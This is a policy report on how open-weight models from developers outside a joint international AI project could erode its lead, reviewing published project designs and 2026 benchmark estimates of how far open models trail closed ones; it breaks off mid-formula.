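# Open-weight AI developers outside a joint international AI project

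## The joint project, open-weight models and the argument about a floor

A joint international AI project is a body, of any legal form, through which several states would develop their most advanced AI together. Proposals for one usually rest on the hope that pooling the work would end or ease the race between companies and between countries. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers outside a joint project could go on publishing such models, and the best of them at any date sets a floor, which is the level of capability available to anyone with enough hardware. This raises the questions of whether a rising floor would force the project to keep advancing when its members would rather slow down, and whether those members could stop open releases in their own countries.

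### What publishing the weights does

A language model turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and turns the result into a prediction of the next fragment of text. Training sets the weights, and accounts for most of the expense of making a model. Anyone who copies the file of weights pays only for storage. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) explains that a business can run an open-weight model on its own servers and fine-tune it (train it a little further on its own examples) without paying to train one from scratch.

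Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, about twelve days after it began selling access to the model. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Even a version compressed to half a byte per parameter needs about 1.4 terabytes, which is too much for a single consumer machine, as the Chinese technology site ITHome noted in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Running the model therefore requires owning or renting a fair amount of server hardware. The licence lets users modify and redistribute the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot.

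Publication is irreversible because the copies sit on other people's disks and work without any connection to the developer. A licence gives the developer little more than a claim against firms it can identify and sue. A closed model is easy to withdraw, because its developer keeps the weights and offers access only through its own service or not at all. In June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from two of its models, and the company took both offline for everyone. Dawn, which reported the episode, pointed out that no company or government can do the same to a model whose files are already public. Any restriction on a published model therefore has to be built in before release. For this reason, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. According to company figures reported by Metro Libre, the published model solved 81 per cent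 of the problems in a hard security test, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version.

Open-weight models are also not necessarily fully open source. Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project* defines a fully open model as one released with its training data, training code and logs as well as its weights. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI calls the release of weights alone "open distribution", because outsiders still cannot see how the developer built the model or what it learned from (Stanford HAI, *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough*, 2026). The weights are enough to establish a floor, but data and code would also help other developers train the next model.

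### Why states would pool their work

A company that stops for three months to test a model may lose customers to a competitor, and a state that stops may fall behind a rival. Each therefore has a reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. A body that ran the only frontier programme (the frontier being the highest capability that any model has reached, released or not) would have no competitor to fall behind. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, makes roughly this argument. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The note argues that even a short monopoly on developing AGI would give the project room to slow down at the most dangerous stage, when a halt of only a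 few months might be very valuable. It is tentative about all this, and lists among the possible drawbacks a bureaucracy that lets competitors get ahead.

Many people call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Others use the label for testing institutes or shared computing centres that would build no frontier models, and the argument about a floor is much weaker against those.

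### The argument in steps

Supporters expect the project to be beneficial because its lead would allow it to proceed more cautiously. Open-weight models threaten that lead.

1. Outside developers, meaning companies, laboratories or state programmes that the project's rules do not bind, keep publishing the weights of strong models.
2. Their models stay close behind the frontier. The lag, which is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it, remains short.
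3. If the project slows down and the outside developers do not, the floor rises to the level of the project's own models.
4. A project in that position loses users, money, members or its influence over safety.
5. The member states want to avoid the loss, so the project must keep advancing, and the pressure that they founded it to escape is back.

How long a project keeps its lead depends on how fast each side moves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026 (six to seven for cyber capabilities alone). If a project starts with a four-month lead and then halts, outside developers moving at the frontier's old pace catch up in four months. If the project slows to half speed instead, they take eight months. They also take eight months if the project halts but they can manage only half the old pace. If both sides slow to half speed, the outside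 developers never catch up. A project that does not release its best model has a longer lead than any comparison of released models can show.

The outside developers' pace can also change. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, is behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American companies have got better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Both details come from unnamed people Reuters interviewed for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published in The Business Times. If outside developers depend on frontier models to progress, a joint project that slows down and guards its outputs will slow them too.

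These developers also may not keep publishing their weights. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in its top series to be open. Three months later it offered the successor, Qwen4-Max Preview, only by subscription and disclosed no plan to release its weights, the Korean outlet OhmyNews reported in *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments regard models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos as risky, China will not want them open either.

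The earlier steps do not fully support the "must" in the last step. If outsiders are about to catch up with the project, its members could advance, but they could also try to slow the outsiders, bring them in, or accept that they will catch up. Whether the members could accept that depends on what they would lose.

### Four things a project could lose

Supporters of a joint project worry most about losing safety influence. A project has this influence when its decisions change how people build and use the most capable systems. It can test a model before anyone else has one like it, refuse dangerous requests and set conditions on access. Once an open-weight model has the same abilities, people can use them without the project's permission, and nobody can reliably monitor what they do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which favours openness where the risks are manageable, concedes that even well-intentioned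 openness can undermine safety where nobody is able to monitor misuse and respond to it. But the danger begins when the floor reaches a harmful level of capability, however capable the project's own models are by then, and building a better closed model does not remove the published one. Staying ahead lets the project see some months early what will become available to everyone, so it can prepare defences. That is a good reason to keep some lead but a much weaker reason to go at full speed, particularly if outside developers learn from whatever the project releases.

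The argument about revenue is more straightforward. A developer can charge a high price for a capability that nobody else offers, but not once a free model of similar quality is available. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that access to Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, cost a third as much as access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American laboratories are "clearly worried". How much this would matter to a joint project depends on who pays for it. In Forethought's version, members buy equity and expect a return, so a fall in prices would hurt it. A project that relied on government contributions, as CERN does, could continue its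 work even if it lost the market.

A state's military and political power depends on what it has that its rivals lack. A published model is available to every state, so it can erase an advantage without giving one to any state in particular. States would still differ in power, because one with large data centres can run thousands of copies of a model that a poorer state can barely run at all. A government that fears a rival will also look at the rival's best system, even if it is unreleased, so competitive pressure would persist even if every developer stopped publishing models. Open weights increase the number of states and groups that have a capable model.

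The fourth loss is the project's appeal to members. A smaller state would join largely for fear that others will build the most powerful AI without it, leaving it with neither access nor a say. A high floor provides part of that access. People's Daily reports that Singapore's national AI programme has already built a language model for Southeast Asia on Alibaba's open Qwen. It did not have to join anyone's project to do so. A country that relies on another's closed model, by contrast, can lose it overnight, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed. But downloading a model does not give a country votes, equity or a share in decisions about what gets built. A high floor therefore does more damage to a project that mainly offers its members access than to one that offers them control.

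### Who is inside

All of this depends on who joins the project, because the developers who set the floor are concentrated in one country. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that Chinese laboratories led in open weights for most of 2026, before the American companies Nvidia and Reflection released their own models in October. In September, Xiaomi held the top open-weight place on Artificial Analysis's widely used index, according to Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index in late October, the leading models with released weights came from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher but was not yet available for download. The main European publisher of open weights is Mistral, whose newest release is covered in PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

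| Developer | Country | Recent model and state of its weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash, published | Artificial Analysis |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.3, published; GLM-5.5 behind schedule | Artificial Analysis; The Business Times |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in early November | ITHome |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-Max, publication announced in August; Qwen4-Max Preview, subscription only | OhmyNews |
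| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, published in September | Franzen |
| Mistral | France | Large 4, published in early November | PYMNTS |
| Nvidia, Reflection | United States | Models for companies' own servers, published in October | PYMNTS |

A project of the United States and its allies would contain the strongest closed developers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* in mid-November. Every Chinese company in the table would remain outside, so the argument applies fully to this project. The members could influence those companies only indirectly, for example through the supply of computing power. An American rule in force since 19 November restricts the companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Analysts consulted for VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)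 expect its effects to be uneven. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on such centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Robinson, Segerie and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of middle powers, which it calls bridge powers, could produce frontier models, and that these states need one for their sovereignty and security. Such a project would start behind both the American closed models and the Chinese open ones, so it could not slow the race by slowing itself. The floor set by open-weight models would be a problem from the first day, because few of the project's own citizens would have a reason to use its model if they could download a better one. But the project could also start from published weights, as Singapore did, and publish its own. Apertus, an open-source model built in Switzerland,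 already runs on computers pooled by public and private bodies in several countries, including Austria, Norway and Australia (Taipei Times, 2025).

A project that included both the United States and China could, in principle, bind every developer in the table except Mistral. The claim that outsiders stay close behind would then rest on Mistral and on newcomers, and none of the models that led the open-weight rankings in the autumn of 2026 came from a third country. The floor would probably rise much more slowly, though it would not sink, because K3.1 Pro and its predecessors would stay in circulation and people would go on improving them. The project would have this effect only if each government also forbade its own companies to publish their models' weights, and both governments would meet resistance or have doubts of their own. Xinhua presents open release as China's answer to an oligopoly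 of Western companies. Open release also has corporate support in the United States. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other firms signed a letter supporting open weights in July, and that Google and OpenAI joined them within days but Anthropic did not. The letter, which Microsoft (2026) posted, describes open models as part of the foundation of American leadership in AI. If either government left its companies free to publish, those companies would in effect be outside developers, even though their own state had joined the project.

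## What published designs for a joint project say about outside open developers

The project's founding rules would determine whether member states had to restrain their own companies, and the published designs differ widely. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects called "CERN for AI". Some would create a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial laboratories or secure computing power for Europe, and others would test models. Chatham House used the label when discussing the lack of a single global institution for research on safer AI. Outside developers are a problem mainly for projects that would build frontier models or decide who may build them. The designs for such projects would forbid outsiders to train strong models, have the project try to stay ahead of outsiders, or have it publish weights of its own.

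Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the plainest prohibition, giving one institution the sole right to develop advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt frontier development instead of pooling it. It is therefore not a joint project, but it would bind the same outside developers. Forethought's note, by the philosopher William MacAskill, combines a joint project with a ban on frontier training elsewhere. Miles Brundage, former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* a US-led project that would keep well ahead of everyone else. The bridge powers in the blueprint by Robinson and colleagues would also compete on capability, but from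 behind. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes a project that would begin by publishing its weights.

| Design | Members | Funding | Its own weights | Means against outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Open to all states; the US and China could lead | Member states | Kept secret | Ban on large training runs; export controls on chips |
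| Scher and colleagues | Coalition led by the US and China | No joint frontier development to fund | No new frontier models; current safe uses continue | Legal limits on training and research, with verification |
| Forethought | A few founding democracies; the US holds 52% of votes | Members buy equity | Kept secure, under shared control | Ban on frontier training elsewhere; incentives to cooperate |
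| Brundage | The US and allies first, eventually all states | Governments and companies pool resources; commercial terms left open | Publishes weaker models in the last stage | More computing power and talent; secrecy; surveillance |
| Robinson and colleagues | Mid-sized economies outside the US and China | Members' money, computing power and staff | Founders decide; licensing assumed | Competition only |
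| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and EEA states, UK, Switzerland, Canada | €30–35 billion over three years from the EU, members and private partners | Published at first, later licensed, finally kept in-house | Competition; no access for untrusted firms |

### Forbidding outside development

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that member states outlaw every training run above a set amount of computation, and suggest a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Each member would order its cloud-computing companies, which work with almost all AI developers, to refuse larger runs. Hausenloy and colleagues see no need for new domestic monitoring because these companies already track the size of runs for business purposes. Members would also verify one another's enforcement and use export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment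 against countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

*IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), a proposal published by the Future of Life Institute, ties chips to membership even more directly. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of computing power. In return, the joint project would share its frontier models under the supervision of a separate monitoring agency.

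These measures take effect before a model exists. An outside developer that cannot train a strong model has none to publish, so the members might not need a separate ban on publication, which would raise its own legal questions. A limit on training would hold back the capabilities of future open models, but it would not affect weights that are already public, and fine-tuning those takes too little computation to come near the limit.

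The limit also works only while computation remains a good measure of capability. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that such a threshold "may become unviable" as models become "smaller and cheaper to build", and they would respond by lowering it over time. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by two thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁴ after a little over four years, and a fixed limit would then permit it. To keep such a model illegal, the members would have to cut the limit at the same rate. The limit would eventually cover the specialised medical and commercial systems that Hausenloy and colleagues promise to leave alone.

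The same paper accepts the risk from models below the limit on the grounds that they act under human supervision. That assumption was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now, when developers publish the weights of models meant to carry out long tasks as agents with little supervision.

MAGIC depends heavily on the ban because it is designed to develop AI slowly. It would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones, and would stop and wait if it failed. The authors expect safer methods to make models somewhat less capable and commercially appealing. "In a competitive environment," they write, "this means that unsafe systems will be favored." *Taking control* (2023), which adopts the MAGIC proposal, says the global limit on computation would let the consortium do its research without "getting locked into a dangerous race". If outsiders could keep training, MAGIC would be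 in the position that the argument about a floor describes.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as the scale of training. They aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the world can develop it safely. The ban would cover research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This addresses a weakness of the MAGIC design, since a limit on computation alone leaves outsiders free to look for methods that need less of it. But a research ban is harder to enforce, because a few people can start work on a new training method with a small experiment, while a large data centre is difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address political feasibility, though they suggest that national bans in the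 United States and a few other countries could come first.

Forethought's design is less strict about how the project gets its monopoly. MacAskill thinks that most of the benefit comes from having a monopoly on developing AGI, whether in law or in fact, and from limiting the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. A monopoly in fact requires only that outsiders be too far behind to matter, which is hard to sustain if open-weight models follow within months. Making the monopoly legal requires the outsiders' governments to cooperate. China would not be among the founding democracies, so a ban that the founders applied only to themselves would restrain American laboratories but not Chinese ones. The design includes incentives for non-participants, and the project would have to rely mainly on these to deal with open-weight developers. *My favourite version of an international AGI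 project* (MacAskill 2026), a forum posting of the same note, describes it as "more like work-in-progress" than Forethought's usual publications.

MacAskill's organisational model is Intelsat, an international body that states founded to build and own the global satellite communications system. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), he and Rose Hadshar argue that it is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project or CERN because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, not for war or science. They treat Intelsat as proof that several states can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and that the United States and its allies can gain more this way than if the United States acts alone. Intelsat is useful evidence about ownership and membership, but weaker evidence that such a body could remain exclusive, because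 a competitor to Intelsat had to put its own satellites into orbit, while a customer who wants an alternative to the project's AI may only have to download an open-weight model.

### Staying ahead

Brundage's project would begin with secure chips and data centres, because thieves could otherwise take whatever it developed. Its members would then agree on a safety plan, pool their resources to advance capabilities, and finally distribute the benefits. He expects a project that is far ahead to have time for safety, since a small competitor could not catch up even by ignoring safety completely.

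He also explains the problem more clearly than any of the other designs. If the safety work took longer than planned, the project could slow down, but perhaps only to a limit set by the number and competence of outside companies and countries. The project might have to guess that limit. Open release makes part of the guess easier, because anyone can test a published model, but intelligence services would still have to assess secret programmes.

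The project would rely on having more computing power and engineers than anyone else to keep its lead. It would also divide its technical secrets among separate teams so that no single leak would reveal everything. Brundage compares the project to a sponge that takes in ideas from around the world and lets only some of them out. He worries mostly about "rogue" projects that try to rival it at the frontier. Smaller and slower developers would be outside its scope, and many open-weight developers would count as slower until shortly before they caught up. The design therefore includes little about how to deal with them while the members could still act.

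Brundage considers the objection that better methods discovered elsewhere could make the project irrelevant. He thinks it implausible that such a discovery would outweigh the project's advantages in computing power and secret methods. A large lead would protect people if safety depends on having stronger AI than an attacker. But he cannot rule out that some abilities, such as making new biological weapons, become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, however good the defenders' AI is. In that case, he would use the project's own models to help prepare defences.

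The project would take a long time to gain such a lead. Brundage suggests that one company commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second company match it, the first go to 3 per cent, and so on, so that nobody takes a large risk at once. In the early rounds the member companies would have far more computing power outside the project than in it, and the project could not expect to be ahead of even its own members. He also warns against voting rules that would let a member with a secret programme slow the project down to catch up. A member state whose companies publish strong models could have a similar interest in delay.

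Robinson and colleagues propose a partnership that would reach the frontier and then "track or even surpass" it, with no planned slowdown. It would therefore have to keep up with the pace that American and Chinese developers set. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion, though they caution that these estimates are unreliable. The members would have to pay these rising costs to hold their position. The partnership would also depend on American chips, at least at first.

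The blueprint discusses open-weight models mainly as something governments might choose instead of joining the project. It objects that licences can forbid military or commercial uses, that relying on weaker models imposes costs on a whole economy, and that the leaders will use their profits to widen the gap. It also predicts that national security agencies will press developers to stop releasing weights once the models become dangerous enough. A year later the record is mixed, since Moonshot still releases the weights of its best model but Alibaba has so far kept its newest one closed.

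The authors also give inconsistent estimates of how far behind open models are, with a lag of more than six months in one place and only three months, for certain capabilities, in another. The difference would matter to a government deciding whether to spend billions, because a three-month advantage is a much weaker reason to join.

The partnership would also have reliable AI to offer, and Robinson and colleagues expect demand for it in industries that need control over their tools. They argue that the project "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence". But they also maintain that only models competitive with the frontier would free the members from dependence or weakness. The first claim implies that the project could tolerate highly capable open models from outside developers, but the second implies that it would have to keep up with the frontier.

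### Publishing weights

The plan by Petropoulos and colleagues responds to a call by the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, for a CERN-like institution for AI, which gives it more political backing than the proposals for a global ban. The institution would release its models in three ways, depending on how dangerous they were. At first it would publish them openly so that start-ups and smaller firms could build on them. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to qualified companies in exchange for funding. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell access to them.

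In the first stage, outside open-weight developers pose little threat, since the institution wants capable models to spread and would itself add to those available to the public. They become a problem later, because the plan ties each step to the risk of the institution's own model, regardless of whether an equally capable model is already public. If one is, withholding the institution's version would protect very little and would give users a reason to go elsewhere. Income from licence fees and paid access would also fall. The institution could survive that for a while, since most of its initial money, about 25 billion euros of which would go into data centres, would come from commitments made in advance. It would be more vulnerable afterwards if it came to depend on sales.

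Other designs allow the project to publish models. Brundage would publish weaker models in the final stage of his plan. Robinson and colleagues list open release among the options for their founding members. Publication would help a joint project only if its models were safe enough to release and good enough for people to choose them over the outsiders' models. One version of this idea is to release older models to take users from competitors.

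Both European-led plans cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a developer with fewer resources can come close to the frontier. This makes a late start look feasible, but it also suggests that other late starters could come close to the joint project. That is a problem for any project that depends on keeping its lead. Brundage's version could begin with the companies that are already ahead, whereas the bridge powers would have to catch up with those companies and then rely on nobody else catching up with them. Imitators are less of a threat to an institution that publishes its models, provided that its members are paying for something other than exclusive access.

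## Benchmark measurements of how far open models trail closed ones

Any design that relies on a lead needs an estimate of how long the lead lasts, and estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months. Most of them measure the lag as the number of days between the release of an open-weight model and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same test. The gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open model on a given date.

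The frontier moves in jumps rather than at a steady rate, so the gap in scores can change without the lag in time changing, and vice versa. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied the procedure to Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in mid-June 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then about a week old, scored 60. Its release widened the gap to nine points but did not change the lag, because GPT-5.4 was still the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's level.

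The measured lag also depends on which release dates are used. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but opened access to it only in April 2025, so counting from the announcement adds almost four months to any lag behind o3. Open developers may also offer a model before releasing its weights. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, a difference of up to eleven days, which is noticeable when the whole lag may be three months.

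### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Few models have scores on all the same benchmarks, so a simple average would be misleading. Epoch therefore estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, fitting these values by computer to reproduce all the known scores as closely as possible. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150.

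The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, uses a simpler method of the same family. In the version that CAISI (2026) published, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. A model solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its capability. On the centre's scale, a lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Where the DeepSeek model has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 times in 100.

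Epoch AI first estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in capability was seven ECI points. The gap varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

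The average lag of four months for 2026 covers January to late May, and the average gap over that period is eight points. In Epoch AI's table, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores slightly less, at 150. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with about 153.4. Kimi K2.6's lag is the 153 days between its release and Gemini 3 Pro's, or five months.

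The gap on 20 April was about six points, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 157.7. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to almost eight points. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so it grew by three days in that time and would have reached 191 days by 28 May, the end of Epoch AI's period. Averaging over every day, as Epoch AI did in 2026, therefore gives a longer lag than averaging over release days.

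Epoch AI's average lag is nevertheless shorter than five months, mainly because it uses a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI repeatedly resamples the benchmark results at random and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these samples. Under this rule, Kimi K2.6 might count as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, although its score is 2.6 points lower. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models stronger than GPT-5.2 Pro on 5 February 2026. Counted from that date, the lag on 20 April would be about 75 days instead of 153.

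This also explains why a gap of eight points corresponds to a lag of only four months. Epoch AI has elsewhere estimated that the frontier has risen 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, and at that rate eight points take 6.4 to 6.9 months. If Epoch AI required the open model's own score to exceed the closed model's, its average lag would be six months, close to what the gap implies. The four-month figure is the time until one can no longer be confident that the open model is worse, so six months is the better figure for when outsiders will probably have drawn level.

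The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open developers are falling behind. The confidence interval around the first estimate already included four months, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates. In 2025 it averaged over levels of the index, so a large jump counted heavily even if open developers matched it quickly.

### Two models on five tests

Government testers have examined two leading open models of 2026. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model's overall capability at the level of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models on computer security for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short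 exercises and several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack through a long series of steps.

| Test | Source | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Lag of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | DeepSeek and Z.ai, as cited by CAISI | About 2 months | 2 months or less, for coding |
| Artificial Analysis index | yaroslavvb | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
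| Short cyber exercises | UK AISI | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack | UK AISI | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| Mixed tests, some private | CAISI | 8 months | 6 months |

A single model's measured lag can be four times as long on one test as on another. Open models do best on established public tests, especially those on which all leading models score near the maximum. On three sets of mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored between 96 and 100 per cent, which left little room for a gap. On a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

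CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, showed a similar pattern. The model was three points behind GPT-5 on graduate-level science questions and slightly ahead on one mathematics test. But it solved only 40 per cent of the security challenges in Cybench, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5.

The American figures warrant some caution because NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI, and a long Chinese lag suits that purpose. However, the centre chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results. The British institute, using its own tests, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, and the American centre had picked the same model as the match for GLM-5.2's overall cyber capabilities. The American centre also compares Chinese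 models with American ones, which is not quite the same as comparing open models with closed ones. For example, the open model with the highest Cybench score in its table, at 49.5 per cent, was OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is American.

The British estimate of four to seven months was an improvement for open models, which had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. But the institute warned that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded, and that its results did not show whether open models would repeat them. In a joint test that July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag in cyber capabilities dates from October, when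 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured it for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index.

Longer lags also occur outside security. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photographs of furniture assembly.

### Training for the test

Open developers might do well on public benchmarks because they train for them. Epoch AI considers this plausible and lists it as one reason its estimate of the lag may be too low. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, posted online in 2026, supports this explanation. Open models trailed closed ones by roughly eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and by four to six months on public ones.

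Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. According to CAISI, the model was six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test made from real software bugs, but 36 points behind on the private rewriting test. On the private test it did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was two months older.

Open models may also score lower because of how they are tested. To keep their questions secret, private testers often rent the model from a third party rather than use the developer's own service, and a badly configured copy will score too low. Bad configuration does not explain the American results, because the centre ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. UK AISI, which made no special effort to improve open models' performance, thinks it slightly underestimated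 them.

Private tests also tend to be newer, and many involve longer tasks. Open models may be worse at long tasks, whatever they trained on. The available results do not separate this effect from that of training for benchmarks, which closed developers also have reasons to do. The distinction matters less for a joint project, because in either case open models are further behind on unfamiliar work than their public scores suggest. Six to eight months is therefore a more realistic estimate than four months for the general lag in the first half of 2026.

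### Whether the lag is shrinking

For a project that takes years to set up, the trend in the lag would matter more than its present size, and the evidence on the trend conflicts. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a straight line through the lags on Artificial Analysis's main index, which had been falling since the summer of 2024. The line reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin did not believe this forecast, and when he repeated the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months.

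On 3 December, Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and that Amazon's Ergo, another open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The 93-day gap is at the short end of the estimates for the year.

The research firm SemiAnalysis makes the most confident claim that the lag is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open developers took to match the first closed model of each era. They report that this time halved from one era to the next. It was 8.5 months for the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1-preview, and 4.8 months for the models built to work as agents, which began with Claude Opus 4.5.

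Using a fresh set of tests for each era avoids benchmarks that every model passes. But the trend rests on three data points, and the analysts chose where each era began after the fact. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the third era's tests, and open models took six months to outscore it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. The analysts also write that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

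Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47. Part of this 18-point gap arose because the index added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that measures how often a model invents facts. The article suggests that tighter American controls on chips and on copying could increase the lag to as much as nine months, from the three to six that Mozilla estimated in September. Raschka's measurement a few weeks later does not yet support this forecast.

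### Closed models that nobody outside can use

All these lags start when a company releases a closed model, but the company has the model earlier than that. A lag counted from the end of training is

lag from release + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

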